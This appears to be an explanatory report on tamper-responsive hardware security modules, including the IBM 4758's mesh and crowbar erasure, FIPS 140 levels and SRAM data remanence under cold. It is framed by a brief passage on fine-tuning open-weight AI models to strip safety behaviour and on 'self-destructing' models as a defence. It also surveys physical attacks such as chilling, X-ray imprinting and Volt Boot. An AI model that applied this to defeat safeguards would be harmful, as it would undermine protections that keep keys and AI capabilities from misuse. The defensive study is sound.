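# Tamper-responsive hardware that erases its secrets, the attacks that outrun it, and what this means for self-destructing AI models

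## What does tamper-responsive hardware do, and what is it racing against?

Tamper-responsive hardware is computing equipment that erases its secrets when its sensors detect a physical intrusion. The secrets are usually cryptographic keys, short strings of bits that lock and unlock much larger amounts of data. Banks, the classic customers, keep the keys that protect their customers' PINs in sealed computers called hardware security modules (HSMs), which must protect those keys from thieves, visiting engineers and the bank's own programmers. An HSM is one kind of secure coprocessor, a small computer in a tamper-responsive package that holds keys and runs trusted code.

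Erasure takes time, and a memory chip can hold traces of its contents for a while after it loses power. An attacker who works fast enough can recover the secrets before they are gone. Engineers and attackers have competed over these delays for decades, and a similar contest now arises over AI models.

### Vaults, seals and alarms

According to the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011), engineers mostly treat "tamper-proof", a word popular in marketing, as an aspiration. They talk instead about four techniques: tamper resistance, tamper evidence, tamper detection and tamper response. The usual explanation of these techniques comes from *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, in which the IBM engineer Weingart (2000) uses comparisons from banking.

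A bank vault is an example of tamper resistance. Its thick steel forces an attacker to bring heavy tools and spend a long time. But if the burglar tidies up, the owner may discover the break-in much later or never. Heavy equipment can also be stolen whole. Weingart mentions thieves who took entire cash machines with towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles.

Tamper evidence leaves a mark that an inspector can find later. One kind of paint contains tiny balloons of a second colour, which bleeds onto the surface when somebody scratches it. Heating and quenching aluminium covers it in fine cracks that form a different pattern on every piece, so an inspector can compare the case with an earlier photograph. These methods don't stop an intruder, and they are useless if nobody inspects the device.

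Tamper detection and tamper response together work like a burglar alarm. Weingart treats them as one thing, but this section separates them because each takes its own amount of time. The encyclopedia entry *Tamper Detection* (Caddy, 2011) defines detection as a device's ability to sense that an attempt to compromise it is in progress. Designers typically fit several sensors, each covering a single threat, such as drilling, extreme cold, odd supply voltages or X-rays. Response is the automatic action that follows. A siren may be enough in an attended building, but a device in an attacker's laboratory has no one to alert, so it destroys whatever the attacker is after.

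Destroying the thing being guarded makes sense for information, though not for gold, because a thief can copy a key and leave the original where it was. A guard who arrives ten minutes after the copying is too late to keep the key secret.

The technical name for this destruction is zeroization, the deliberate erasure of keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *zeroization*, nobody should afterwards be able to recover any information about the key's value, so leaving even half a key behind would be a failure.

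### From weighted codebooks to the lid switch

The idea is much older than electronics. Navies weighted their codebooks so that they would sink when thrown overboard, and British ministers' aides carried state papers in lead-lined boxes for the same reason. Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* gives more examples. Some codes were printed in water-soluble ink. Russian one-time pads, sheets of random key for a single use, were printed on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. One American cipher machine of the Second World War came with thermite charges to melt it down.

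All of these needed a person with enough time to act. The crew of the German cruiser *Magdeburg* had the means and some warning, but not enough time. In August 1914 the ship ran aground off the Estonian coast and could not get free. Her crew destroyed the forward part of the ship, but two Russian cruisers arrived before they could finish, and on 26 August the Russian navy seized intact codebooks, as the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1914* (2024) recounts. One of them, copy number 151 of the German navy's signal book, is now at The National Archives in Kew. Its catalogue entry, *Signal code book*, records that it reached Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreakers, in October 1914.

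Older methods of destroying secrets depended on a vigilant operator, who had even less time to act in a surprise attack than in a shipwreck. According to *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996), designers stopped relying on operators because enemies kept capturing equipment by surprise. Engineers therefore built some mechanical cipher machines so that opening the case wiped the key settings, and early electronic devices did the same with a switch. The Visa security module, which banks used to generate and check PINs, was basically a safe with a microcomputer inside, and lifting the lid cut power to the memory that held the keys. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* explains that in early modules of this type, maintenance crews also erased the memory when they opened the lid to change the batteries, and the bank's key custodians had to reload the keys.

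### Why a device erases the key and leaves the data

Whether cutting the power erases anything depends on the kind of memory.

- **SRAM** (static random-access memory) holds each bit in a small loop of transistors that stays in one of two states for as long as it has power. It needs very little current when idle, so a small battery can keep a key alive in it for years.
- **DRAM** (dynamic random-access memory) is the main memory of ordinary computers. It stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and since the charge leaks, the computer has to refresh it many times a second.
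- **Flash** traps charge behind an insulating layer and keeps its contents for years with no power at all. Phones and solid-state drives use it for storage.

SRAM and DRAM are volatile, so they lose their contents without power, though not at once. This helps a device that may have to erase itself during an attack. The lid switch only has to break the power connection, which takes no energy and no working processor. Overwriting the memory with zeros takes power, and Weingart points out that nobody can guarantee power in a catastrophe. The problem is worse for non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is cut. Smartcards kept their keys in one such memory, EEPROM, an older relative of flash. Anderson and Kuhn explain that clearing an EEPROM cell takes a relatively high voltage, so an attacker who removes that voltage can prevent the erasure. Battery-backed SRAM is therefore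 the standard choice for keys in an HSM.

Encryption lets a small amount of SRAM protect a very large amount of data. An AI model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A drive that writes five gigabytes a second would need almost seven minutes to overwrite it, which is far too long if an intruder is already at the case. But if the owner has encrypted the file, reading it requires a key of perhaps 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and only the key has to be erased. The encrypted file remains, but to read it an attacker would have to break the cipher or guess the key from about 10^77 possibilities. This method is called cryptographic erase, and according to NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), it typically takes a fraction of a second.

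According to NIST, the method works only if the owner encrypts the data before it reaches the storage device and later destroys every copy of the key, including backups. A running computer must decrypt data to work on it, so its processor and memory hold readable data and working copies of the key, which must be erased along with the stored key. The design that Weingart presents as the commercial state of the art in 2000 has circuitry for this.

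### Who is attacking

How fast a device must erase its secrets depends on who is attacking it. In 1991 IBM engineers sorted attackers into three classes that are still used. Class I, the "clever outsiders", are often very intelligent but know too little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class II, the "knowledgeable insiders", have specialised training and experience, good instruments and potential access to most of the system. Class III, the "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists, analyse a design in depth and invent new attacks. They may also recruit people from Class II.

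Manufacturers aimed their products at these classes. An ordinary microcontroller was meant to keep out clever outsiders, while IBM built its 4758 coprocessor to stop funded organisations. The boundaries between the classes have since blurred. In 1996, Anderson and Kuhn were already reporting that pay-TV pirates used focused ion beam workstations, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip. These machines cost several million dollars, but a pirate could rent time on one. Anderson and Kuhn also exposed the working chip of a smartcard with $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* now calls the classification a bit dated, and adds commercial competitors and university security teams to Class III.

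Access matters at least as much as skill. For Anderson and Kuhn, the critical question is whether the attacker can be alone with the device. A service engineer could have defeated the Visa module's lid switches by disabling them on one visit and taking the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the modules in a watched computer room. An attacker who owns the device is hard for any tamper response to stop, because they can work on it in private, take their time, and buy more copies to practise on.

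### The two races

With a volatile memory and an automatic response, the contest comes down to a comparison of times. Five quantities are enough to describe it.

*Detection time* runs from the start of the intrusion until a sensor trips. *Response time* runs from that moment until the device has completed its erasing action, such as cutting power to the key memory. *Disabling time* is how long the attacker needs, from the start of the intrusion, to disable the sensors or the erasing circuit. *Remanence time* and *read-out time* both start when the memory loses power. Remanence time is how long the memory keeps enough data for the attacker to recover the secret. Read-out time is how long the attacker needs to restore power to the memory and read it. Restoring power is the urgent step, because the data then stops fading and the attacker can take as long as needed to read it.

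The designer wants two inequalities to hold:

1. detection time + response time < disabling time
2. remanence time < read-out time

If the device loses the first race while the memory still has power, the attacker reads the key. Even if the device wins, it must also win the second race, because the memory's contents take time to fade once the power is cut.

Weingart describes an attack that involves both races. A shaped charge is an explosive that focuses its force into a narrow jet, and precision versions were sold for cutting and welding. The jet can approach 25,000 feet per second. At that speed it crosses a centimetre of packaging in a little over a microsecond, so the attacker could win the first race by destroying the erasing circuit before it removes power from the memory. But the explosion may well cut off the memory's power too, and its contents would then begin to decay. By his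 estimate, the attacker would have between a few seconds and a minute to finish opening the package and reconnect the power. He reports no trial of this, so the figures show what a designer has to worry about more than what anyone has done. Still, the two races differ in duration by a factor of a million or more, and a designer has to plan for both to protect the key.

Attackers can also lengthen the remanence time by chilling the memory. If they get past the sensors without tripping any of them, the detection time is infinite and the speed of the eraser is irrelevant. Designers can shorten the detection time by using more sensitive sensors, but these raise more false alarms, and every false alarm destroys a good key.

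### Weights as the secret

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model can do. Some developers keep them private, and an HSM-like device could guard them by encrypting them and erasing the key if someone tampers with the device. Other developers publish them. Anyone can download, copy and change such an open-weight model, usually by fine-tuning it, which is a further round of training that is generally far cheaper than the first. Fine-tuning can teach a model useful tasks such as summarising legal contracts, but it can also undo a developer's efforts to keep the model from helping with, say, the design of a weapon. This has led researchers to the idea of a self-destructing model, one trained so that fine-tuning it towards a forbidden use ruins its performance, much as drilling into an HSM makes it erase its key.

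The question is whether a device can destroy the key to a set of weights before a well-equipped thief gets the key, and whether a model already in an attacker's hands can be made to lose a capability before the attacker gets that capability working.

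## How does a secure coprocessor detect an intrusion and erase its keys?

The IBM 4758 is a useful example because its designers published an unusual amount about it. It went on sale in August 1997 as a card for ordinary servers. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) explains how it works. The card holds a complete small computer, with a 66 MHz processor, DRAM, flash, encryption circuits and a small battery-backed SRAM for secrets. Customers could load their own software. The designers had in mind applications such as an electronic wallet that keeps its private key and balance on the card, which gives the owner a strong incentive to tamper with it.

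Smith and Weingart did not trust tamper evidence to protect a secure coprocessor, because they feared that a skilled adversary could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. They also did not expect any affordable casing to keep a determined attacker out. They used tamper resistance only to make entry difficult enough that the attacker would trip a sensor on the way in.

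### The mesh and its wrapping

The main sensor is a mesh of fine conductors packed densely around the device. If a conductor breaks or shorts, the device treats it as an intrusion. IBM's µABYSS prototype of the mid-1980s had a simple version. Its builders wound thin nichrome wire loosely around the electronics, set it in epoxy and connected it to a sensing circuit. Nichrome has a high electrical resistance, so the circuit could detect small changes as well as a clean break.

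The winding pattern affects such a sensor's sensitivity. If the wire is wound around the package in a plain coil of 100 turns, a drill bit that joins two neighbouring turns bypasses one turn, and the resistance falls by only 1%. If the builder folds the wire in half and then winds the two halves side by side, neighbouring strands can be far apart along the wire. A short at a random spot then bypasses half the wire on average, which is much easier to detect. Weingart recommends this folding in his survey, along with insulation that looks like the surrounding resin and dissolves in the same chemicals.

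An attacker could defeat wire in epoxy by slowly wearing the epoxy away and connecting a bypass around the exposed wire. IBM's later designs made the conductors harder to find and connect to. The 4753, launched in 1991, had a membrane printed with conductive ink. For the 4758, according to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, IBM doped four overlapping zigzag conductors into a sheet of urethane, a type of plastic. Copper tracks on a circuit board would have been cheaper, but Weingart notes that they run in regular lines and that an attacker can easily attach a wire to them and feed the sensing circuit a false signal.

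The mesh in the 4758 has several layers, and the circuit also detects accidental contact between them. An attacker has to get through each layer unnoticed while working through the earlier ones, which may still be live. If the chance of doing this were one in ten per layer, and the layers were independent, the chance of getting through four would be one in 10,000. Real layers are not independent, since a technique that works on the first will probably help with the second, but each added layer still gives the attacker another opportunity to make a mistake.

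The factory builds the package from the inside out. Weingart, in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security*, shows the layers in this order:

1. An inner cover goes over the circuit board.
2. The mesh goes around the cover like gift wrap. A thin, flexible cable for data and power comes out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would need a hole in the mesh.
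3. Potting, a resin that sets hard, surrounds the wrapped package. It closely resembles the material of the conductors, so a solvent or a cutting tool that removes one is likely to damage the other. The sheet beneath it is uneven, so a machine cutting to a fixed depth will probably go too deep somewhere.
4. A grounded metal shield encloses everything. It keeps out electrical interference and weakens the radio signals that the electronics give off, from which an eavesdropper might learn something.

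Anderson also describes solid aluminium shielding inside the mesh. An attacker who wanted to cut a slot in the shielding to let signals out would have to get past the mesh first.

This wrapping traps heat, which limited how fast the components inside the IBM 4758 could run, according to *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001).

### From a broken conductor to an empty memory

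The detection circuit runs all the time. When the card is unplugged from its server, the circuit draws on the same small battery that powers the SRAM, so it is still running if somebody removes the card and starts to drill.

1. The drill bit cuts a conductor. The electrical properties of the mesh change, and the detection circuit registers the change.
2. The circuit switches the SRAM's power connection from its supply to ground. This is the crowbar. The name comes from the image of laying a crowbar across the terminals of a power supply to short them.
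3. At the same moment, the circuit puts all the data, address and control lines of the SRAM into a high-impedance state, in which almost no current can flow through them.
4. The circuit holds the rest of the card in reset, so the processor cannot run any instructions. The contents of the DRAM are lost too.

Grounding the supply works much faster than disconnecting it, because a circuit board usually has small capacitors beside each memory chip that steady its supply and can keep powering it afterwards. With typical component values, a 100-nanofarad capacitor charged to 3 volts could power an idle chip drawing one microamp for about 0.3 seconds. If a crowbar with a resistance of one ohm connects the same capacitor to ground, the voltage falls below 1% of its starting value in about half a microsecond. The chip can retain its data after the voltage is gone, particularly in the cold.

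The third step prevents what engineers call back-powering. A memory chip can draw a little current through its signal pins as well as its power pin, so a data line held at a high voltage might let some cells keep their data.

No software takes part in this. Smith and Weingart chose the crowbar because it is simple and works even if the processor does not. To overwrite the SRAM, the processor would need power, an intact circuit and enough time. It has no power on an unplugged card and hardly any time during a fast attack. In the microsecond or so that a shaped charge needs to cross a centimetre of packaging, a 66 MHz processor completes fewer than 100 clock cycles, enough to overwrite a few dozen words of memory at best. Dyer and colleagues later concluded that a software response would have been both too slow and unreliable.

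### Power drop, overwriting and destruction

Weingart's survey compares three ways to erase a memory chip. The simplest is to cut the power, helped by a crowbar circuit that shorts the supply to ground. This takes almost no energy, but it is reliable only if nothing has made the memory retain its data. Cold slows the loss of data, and some treatments cause imprinting, a lasting trace in the memory cells that survives a power cut.

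When Weingart wrote, overwriting was the erasure method most widely accepted in government specifications. It usually meant filling the memory several times with zeros and then with ones. Weingart knew of no proof that random data worked better, and generating it would take longer. Overwriting's main weakness is that it needs reliable power, but unlike a power drop, it also works on a chilled chip. X-rays can defeat both methods by fixing the bits in place before the attacker opens the package.

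Physical destruction is the only one of the three that Weingart considers completely reliable. A charge inside a sealed metal package can destroy the chip and leave barely a sign on the surface. Anderson describes military devices that hold their memory chips in steel cans, each with enough thermite to ruin the chip without letting gas escape. Designers reserve this method for the most sensitive uses, because a device with an incendiary charge is awkward to ship and a false alarm destroys the hardware as well as the key.

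IBM's choice of a crowbar makes sense for a commercial card that has to run on a battery, because a crowbar is fast and needs little energy. But its success depends on the condition of the memory, so the designers had to add sensors to protect that condition.

### Keeping the memory erasable

*Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) explains that erasure was complex because the SRAM had to stay in a state that allowed fast and complete erasure throughout the card's life, even when it had no power from a server. The card's response to an abnormal condition depends on how dangerous the condition is.

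| Condition | What the card does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature below a set limit | Erases the SRAM | Cold memory that keeps its data with its supply grounded |
| Significant ionising radiation | Erases the SRAM | Imprinting, and disruption of the circuits |
| Supply voltage too low for the processor | Holds the processor in reset | Errors that might bypass security checks |
| Supply voltage above its upper limit | Erases the SRAM | Similar errors, or damage |
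| Temperature above the operating limit | Holds the card in reset | Errors caused by heat |
| Temperature above the storage limit | Erases the SRAM | Damage to the protective circuits |
| Missing, extra or badly timed clock pulses | Uses its own internally generated clocks | Skipped instructions |
| Low battery | Gives a warning | An avoidable loss of keys |
| Failed battery | Erases the SRAM | A card with no working alarm |

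The low-temperature sensor must trigger the erasure of the card's keys before the chip gets very cold, because the crowbar may not clear a very cold chip. Weingart says cold starts to have this effect just below freezing.

Radiation is harder to measure well. Imprinting depends on the total dose, but when Weingart wrote his survey, no small, cheap, low-power sensor could add up a dose over time. Designers had to use sensors that measure the intensity at each moment, so an attacker could try a weak source for a long time, always staying below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer sources that could work this way but makes false alarms more likely.

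The card responds less severely to low voltage than to high voltage because the supply passes through the low range every time the server shuts down. The detection circuit must switch to its battery during that drop. If the card treated low voltage as an attack, it would erase its keys at every shutdown. Holding the processor in reset is enough to keep it from running while low voltage makes it prone to errors.

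High voltage can also make a processor misread instructions, and Weingart thought that short high-voltage pulses might imprint SRAM as radiation does, though he had not verified this. He also warned that manufacturers' specifications often don't cover combinations of conditions. A chip that works at its highest rated temperature and at its lowest rated voltage may malfunction when an attacker applies both at once, so the designer has to work out the safe range for all the conditions together.

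Time alone can also cause imprinting. If an SRAM cell stores a 1 for years, it can change physically in a way that later reveals the old value. The 4758's software therefore periodically inverts the stored data, turning every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, so each cell spends part of its life in each state. The software keeps track of which version is in memory so that the key is still usable. Inversion should also help against the attacker with the weak X-ray source, since Weingart worried that low doses could imprint data that never changes.

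### What is left in an opened card

The crowbar clears only volatile memory. An attacker who opens a 4758 can still read its flash, which holds the software and any data saved by applications. Dyer and colleagues state that no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee enough power to erase flash. The 4758 therefore encrypts secret data before storing it in flash and keeps the encryption keys in the battery-backed SRAM.

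Smith and Weingart point out that a program can use the same arrangement to store encrypted data on the server's own disks. The secure storage can then grow as large as the server allows without increasing the amount the card has to erase.

Erasure also removes the card's identity. In the factory, each 4758 generates a public key and a private key, and the private key never leaves the card. The factory signs a certificate for the public key, which certifies that any device able to sign messages with the private key is a genuine, untampered 4758. Once the private key is erased, the damaged card might still run the same software, but it can no longer prove that it is genuine. An attacker could not use it to impersonate an honest electronic wallet, for example.

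Each card generates its own secrets from its own source of randomness, so breaking one card reveals nothing about the secrets in another. An attacker can buy and ruin other cards while learning how to open them, but gets only one attempt at the card that holds the keys they want.

### Why the card cannot wait, and why nobody can revive it

A card's temperature sensor can't distinguish a cold night in a warehouse from an attacker's freezer. The card can't wait to find out which it is, because cooling is the first step of an attack meant to stop the erasure from working. If the card waited until the attacker cut into the mesh, the crowbar would fire, but the cold memory would keep its contents. X-rays pose the same problem. The card has to erase its keys when the attack becomes possible, so it will sometimes erase them when there is no attack.

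Smith and Weingart accepted that innocent events could trigger erasure, and give cold storage and a bungled battery change as examples. They also accepted the inconvenience of arming every card before it leaves the factory, which means every carrier and warehouse must keep it within the safe temperature range. A card needs its secrets before it ships because otherwise somebody could undetectably modify it on the way to the customer.

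IBM wanted to save expensive cards that had erased their keys after a false alarm. A trusted authority could load new keys into an erased card, but it would first have to know that nobody had modified the card. The card used to prove this with its private key, which has been erased. Physical inspection can't replace that proof if an adversary can reassemble a card perfectly. Checking for some other distinguishing feature wouldn't work either, because a dedicated adversary can examine every feature of an erased card and copy it. Smith and Weingart call the problem "basically unsolvable".

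The designers still worked out a compromise. One component would keep revival secrets that tampering did not erase, and the authority would use them to recognise the card. An attacker could extract these secrets by taking a card apart, so the designers limited what revival could achieve. It would destroy any remaining secrets in the card and leave it without a certified key, and the new certificate could show that the card had been revived. IBM's support team considered the difficulty and the consequences of a mistake and decided not to offer revival, so customers could not return an erased 4758 to use.

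### What FIPS 140 Level 4 demands

Buyers cannot check any of this without destroying the card, so they rely on independent testing. The usual standard is FIPS 140, a set of US government requirements for cryptographic devices. Government-approved laboratories test the devices, and the US and Canadian governments review the results. The first version, FIPS 140-1, had four security levels.

Smith and colleagues describe Level 1 of the standard as requiring some assurance about the design but no physical security. Level 2 adds basic physical and software protection. Level 3 is meant to require substantial physical security, and it also restricts how a device handles its secrets. At Level 4, a device must withstand any physical attack the laboratory tries, and its makers must supply a mathematical model of its software and a formal proof that the model is secure. A device's overall level is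 the lowest it achieves in any category.

The physical difference between Levels 3 and 4 is large. Anderson explains that a block of hard, opaque epoxy was enough for a medium-level evaluation. Scraping it off is supposed to damage the components, but a patient attacker with a knife could reach a chip and attach a probe, and experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. The gap exists because IBM's engineers originally proposed six levels, and the standard took the first three as its Levels 1 to 3 and the sixth as its Level 4. Many of the better commercial products aimed for a level in between, which the industry called "Level 3.5".

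The 4758 was the first device to achieve Level 4. Read literally, the requirement meant that the card had to detect every hole, however small, which no sensor can do. IBM, the laboratory and NIST therefore negotiated a specification based on the best drilling and cutting technology of the time. The validation is evidence that the card could detect attacks made with the tools of the late 1990s, but attackers have since acquired better ones.

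Level 4 also covers cold, heat and abnormal voltages. The maker can either fit sensors that respond to them or have the laboratory test the device exhaustively under these conditions. Smith and colleagues thought exhaustive testing was probably impractical for any device with more than one complex component. The paperwork for the 4758 came to nearly 1,000 pages, and working out how to build the package on a production line was at least as complex as designing it.

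One variant of the 4758, the 4758-023, had only Level 3 physical security with added protection against abnormal conditions, according to the copy of its government record in Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117*. Another record kept by Cryptsoft shows that the fully protected card had Level 4 physical security but an overall rating of Level 3 once IBM's operating system was loaded. A buyer who wants the mesh and the crowbar therefore has to check the physical rating rather than the overall one.

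The strongest public evidence from outside the certification process comes from Anderson, who tried hard to attack the 4758 with his students at Cambridge between 2000 and 2005. He writes that they "never figured out how to attack the hardware of the 4758." The group had broken many other devices and had every incentive to publish a success, so their failure makes a cheap attack unlikely, though an intelligence agency could have succeeded in secret. They did get in through the banking software that most customers ran on the card. A programmer with access to the server could send a series of permitted commands that made the card leak PINs or keys, and the sensors did not react because nobody had touched the package.

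### Level 4 devices in 2026

Anderson found that IBM's later 4765 was not hugely different from the 4758, apart from fixes for some bugs his group had found. NIST's *Certificate #3164*, *Certificate #3410* and *Certificate #4079* show that its successors, the 4767, 4768 and 4769, reached overall Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the second version of the standard. The current card, the 4770, also reached that level, and a laboratory validated it in August 2023.

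The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, came into force in 2019 and keeps the four levels. Most of its content is in two international standards it refers to, ISO/IEC 19790:2012 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 for the tests. *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, by the manufacturer Utimaco, summarises Level 4 as requiring active tamper detection and response, protection against environmental failure, and multi-factor authentication, meaning that operators must prove their identity in more than one way. The 4758 already had the first two in the 1990s.

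FIPS 140-2 certificates expired on 21 September 2026. Under NIST's transition rules, devices with those certificates moved to a historical list, and US federal agencies may keep using them only in existing systems. The 4770's certificate had that expiry date, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). The expiry does not affect how well its mesh works, but an agency planning a new system needs a device with a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

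It is unclear when IBM will have one. NIST's *IUT list* (2026) of devices in laboratory testing named two IBM storage products on 28 November but no IBM coprocessor. One of the list's 226 entries is withheld, and a device that has moved on to government review would not be on it.

Utimaco launched the CSe-Series in October 2025 as the successor to its CryptoServer CSe (Utimaco, 2025). The older product had Level 4 physical security but only a Level 3 rating overall (NIST, *Certificate #3886*). A Utimaco module named u.trust Anchor CSe was still under FIPS 140-3 review in early September 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), which does not give the level Utimaco was seeking.

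## How long does a secret survive after the power is cut?

A crowbar circuit can bring an SRAM chip's supply voltage close to zero in about a microsecond. The data takes longer to disappear because each memory cell holds a little charge, most of which has to leak away through transistors that are switched off.

### Why an unpowered cell keeps its bit

An SRAM cell usually consists of six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input, and each inverter's output feeds the other's input. The cell therefore settles with one output at a high voltage and the other near zero, and which side is high determines whether the bit is 1 or 0. The other two transistors connect the cell to the rest of the chip for reading and writing.

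A switched-off transistor still leaks slightly. While the power is on, another transistor replaces the charge that leaks from the high side of the cell. When the power goes off, that charge gradually drains away. If power returns while the high side's voltage is still clearly above the other side's, the inverters amplify the difference and restore the bit. If power returns too late, small manufacturing differences between the two halves of the cell determine which side rises. Most cells settle the same way every time, so each chip has its own power-up pattern, in which roughly half the bits are ones.

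A 2024 conference paper by Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, gives a simple model of the delay:

remanence time ≈ C × ΔV / I

Here C is the capacitance of the cell's high side (the charge it holds per volt), ΔV is how far the voltage can fall before the bit is lost, and I is the leakage current. For illustration, a capacitance of one femtofarad, a tolerable fall of one volt and a leakage current of 0.1 picoamps give a remanence time of 10 milliseconds.

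Temperature enters through the leakage, which is proportional to

e^(−qV / ηkT)

where V is the threshold voltage at which the transistor switches on, T is the absolute temperature, q is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant, and η is a number that depends on the transistor's shape and material. Since the leakage is in the denominator of the first formula, the remanence time grows exponentially as the chip gets colder. With a threshold of 0.7 volts and an η of 1.3, cooling a chip from 20 °C to −25 °C makes its data last about 48 times longer. The formula has no freezing point, no temperature at which the data suddenly becomes safe from decay. Every degree of cooling gives the attacker a little more time.

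### Measurements on SRAM

Hoque and colleagues tested the model by writing a black-and-white picture of Einstein into two kilobytes of SRAM inside a microcontroller. They cut the power, restored it after a delay and compared the picture with the original, lengthening the delay by a millisecond each time. At room temperature the picture began to degrade after about 14 milliseconds, and after 45 milliseconds only the chip's power-up pattern was left. In a freezer at −25 °C, almost all of the picture survived for 600 milliseconds, more than 40 times the delay at which damage began at room temperature.

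The picture faded gradually because some cells kept their bits longer than others. At room temperature the average was about 24 milliseconds, but individual cells ranged from 12 to over 30. Each cell's retention time was consistent, however. Measurements repeated six months later had a correlation of 97% to 98% with the first set.

Separate memory chips can hold data far longer. In the 1980s, engineers had found that SRAM began to retain data for longer at about −20 °C, and some designers set their temperature alarms accordingly. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, checked whether this was still true of eight chips made between 1987 and 2000. He filled each chip with all zeros or all ones, cut the power for a chosen time and counted the surviving bits. In half the trials he connected the supply pin to ground, as a crowbar does, and in the other half he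 left it floating, connected to nothing. These are the results at room temperature, with the current each chip drew when idle:

| Chip and year | Idle current | Remanence time, supply grounded | Remanence time, supply floating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba TC5564, 1989 | 1 nA | 3,519 ms | 13,100 ms |
| Dallas DS2064, 1999 | 2 nA | 2,316 ms | 12,200 ms |
| Samsung K6T0808, 2000 | 9 nA | 1,366 ms | 4,611 ms |
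| NEC D4364C-15L, 1987 | 319 nA | 65 ms | 206 ms |
| Hyundai HY6264, 1996 | 357 nA | 34 ms | 67 ms |
| Hyundai HY62256, 1998 | 384 nA | 65 ms | 206 ms |
| GoldStar GM76C88, 1995 | 1,375 nA | 20 ms | 63 ms |
| NEC D4364C-15, 1987 | 1,697 nA | 12 ms | 37 ms |

Grounding the supply shortened the remanence time in every chip, by a factor of between two and a little over five. Even so, the Toshiba chip would leave an attacker three and a half seconds at room temperature. Weingart estimated that an attacker would need between a few seconds and a minute to finish opening a blasted package and reconnect the power. Most of the chips in the table would lose their data well before then, but the Toshiba might still hold its data if the attacker was quick, even without cooling.

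The chips that drew the least current kept their data the longest, as the leakage model predicts. This is awkward for HSM designers, who would naturally choose a low-power chip to spare the battery. The saving may not be worth the longer retention, since a small 100 milliamp-hour battery could supply even the leakiest chip in the table for more than six years if it powered nothing else.

Cooling widened the differences between chips. Some had to be cooled to −50 °C or below to keep 80% of their data for a minute, but several others kept data for dangerously long times above −20 °C, where an alarm set by the old rule would not have gone off. Two NEC chips of the same type and year differed fivefold because one was a low-power version. Skorobogatov suspected that manufacturers do not control remanence, since ordinary customers do not care about it. He advised designers to test samples of a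 chip before relying on it, and to measure the idle current of every chip in a batch to spot unusual ones quickly.

The effect also appears in memory built into larger chips. *Hardware Security Implications of Reliability, Remanence, and Recovery in Embedded Memory* (Skorobogatov, 2018) measured how long four types of microcontroller kept their data without power at temperatures between −30 °C and 80 °C. At room temperature, one Texas Instruments model kept its data for about 8 milliseconds and one Motorola model for about half a second. At −30 °C these times grew to seconds and minutes. At 80 °C the Motorola chip's data lasted only milliseconds, so heating a memory would speed up its erasure, but Skorobogatov thought a heater would be too bulky and hot to be practical. Samples from the same batch sometimes differed more than the averages of different models did, so a designer can't test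 one chip and assume that others will lose their data as quickly.

### Do smaller transistors hold data longer?

Sources disagree about how the shrinking of transistors over this period has affected remanence. Skorobogatov's 2002 tests suggested that it made data last longer. With its supply grounded, the newer of the two Hyundai chips kept its data for 65 milliseconds, against 34 for the older one, which he attributed to smaller transistors that used less power. The two chips drew almost the same total current, but the newer one has four times as many cells, so each cell leaked about a quarter as much.

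Hoque and colleagues found the opposite. They compared three Cypress memory chips made with 250, 150 and 90 nanometre processes. The 250 nanometre chip kept its data longest and the 90 nanometre chip lost it soonest. They too attributed the difference to leakage, saying that the smaller transistors leaked more.

The findings are compatible, because the formula depends on leakage, capacitance and voltage, and shrinking a transistor can raise or lower leakage. An improved cell design may reduce it. But as transistors got smaller, manufacturers also lowered supply voltages, and they lowered threshold voltages to keep the circuits fast. Leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. Two chips on one side and three on the other are also too few to establish a general rule. Skorobogatov expected in 2018 that denser chips would leak more and hold data for less time, though he warned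 that their lower operating voltages might offset this.

*SRAM Has No Chill* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2025) reports the clearest result for a recent, densely packed processor. Mahmod and Hicks put known data in the processor caches, which are small, fast SRAM memories, of a Raspberry Pi 4 single-board computer. They left the board in a thermal chamber for an hour, cut its power for a few milliseconds and read the caches back. About 50% of the bits were wrong at 0 °C, at −5 °C and at −40 °C, the lowest temperature the processor tolerates. Random data would also be wrong half the time, so none of the stored data had survived.

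This rules out simple chilling as an attack on that processor's caches, and Mahmod and Hicks turned instead to keeping the memory powered, an attack they call Volt Boot. It doesn't show that on-chip SRAM is safe in general, because the microcontroller with Einstein's picture also had on-chip SRAM. It is also weak evidence about HSMs, because engineers design a processor cache for speed and accept its leakage, whereas an HSM keeps its master keys in memory that has to run on a small battery for years.

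### How much of a key is enough

An attacker doesn't need every bit to survive. Skorobogatov takes the case of a 128-bit key from which the attacker has read 115 bits correctly and 13 wrongly, without knowing which are wrong. The number of ways to choose 13 positions out of 128 is

128! / (13! × 115!) ≈ 2.1 × 10^17 ≈ 2^58

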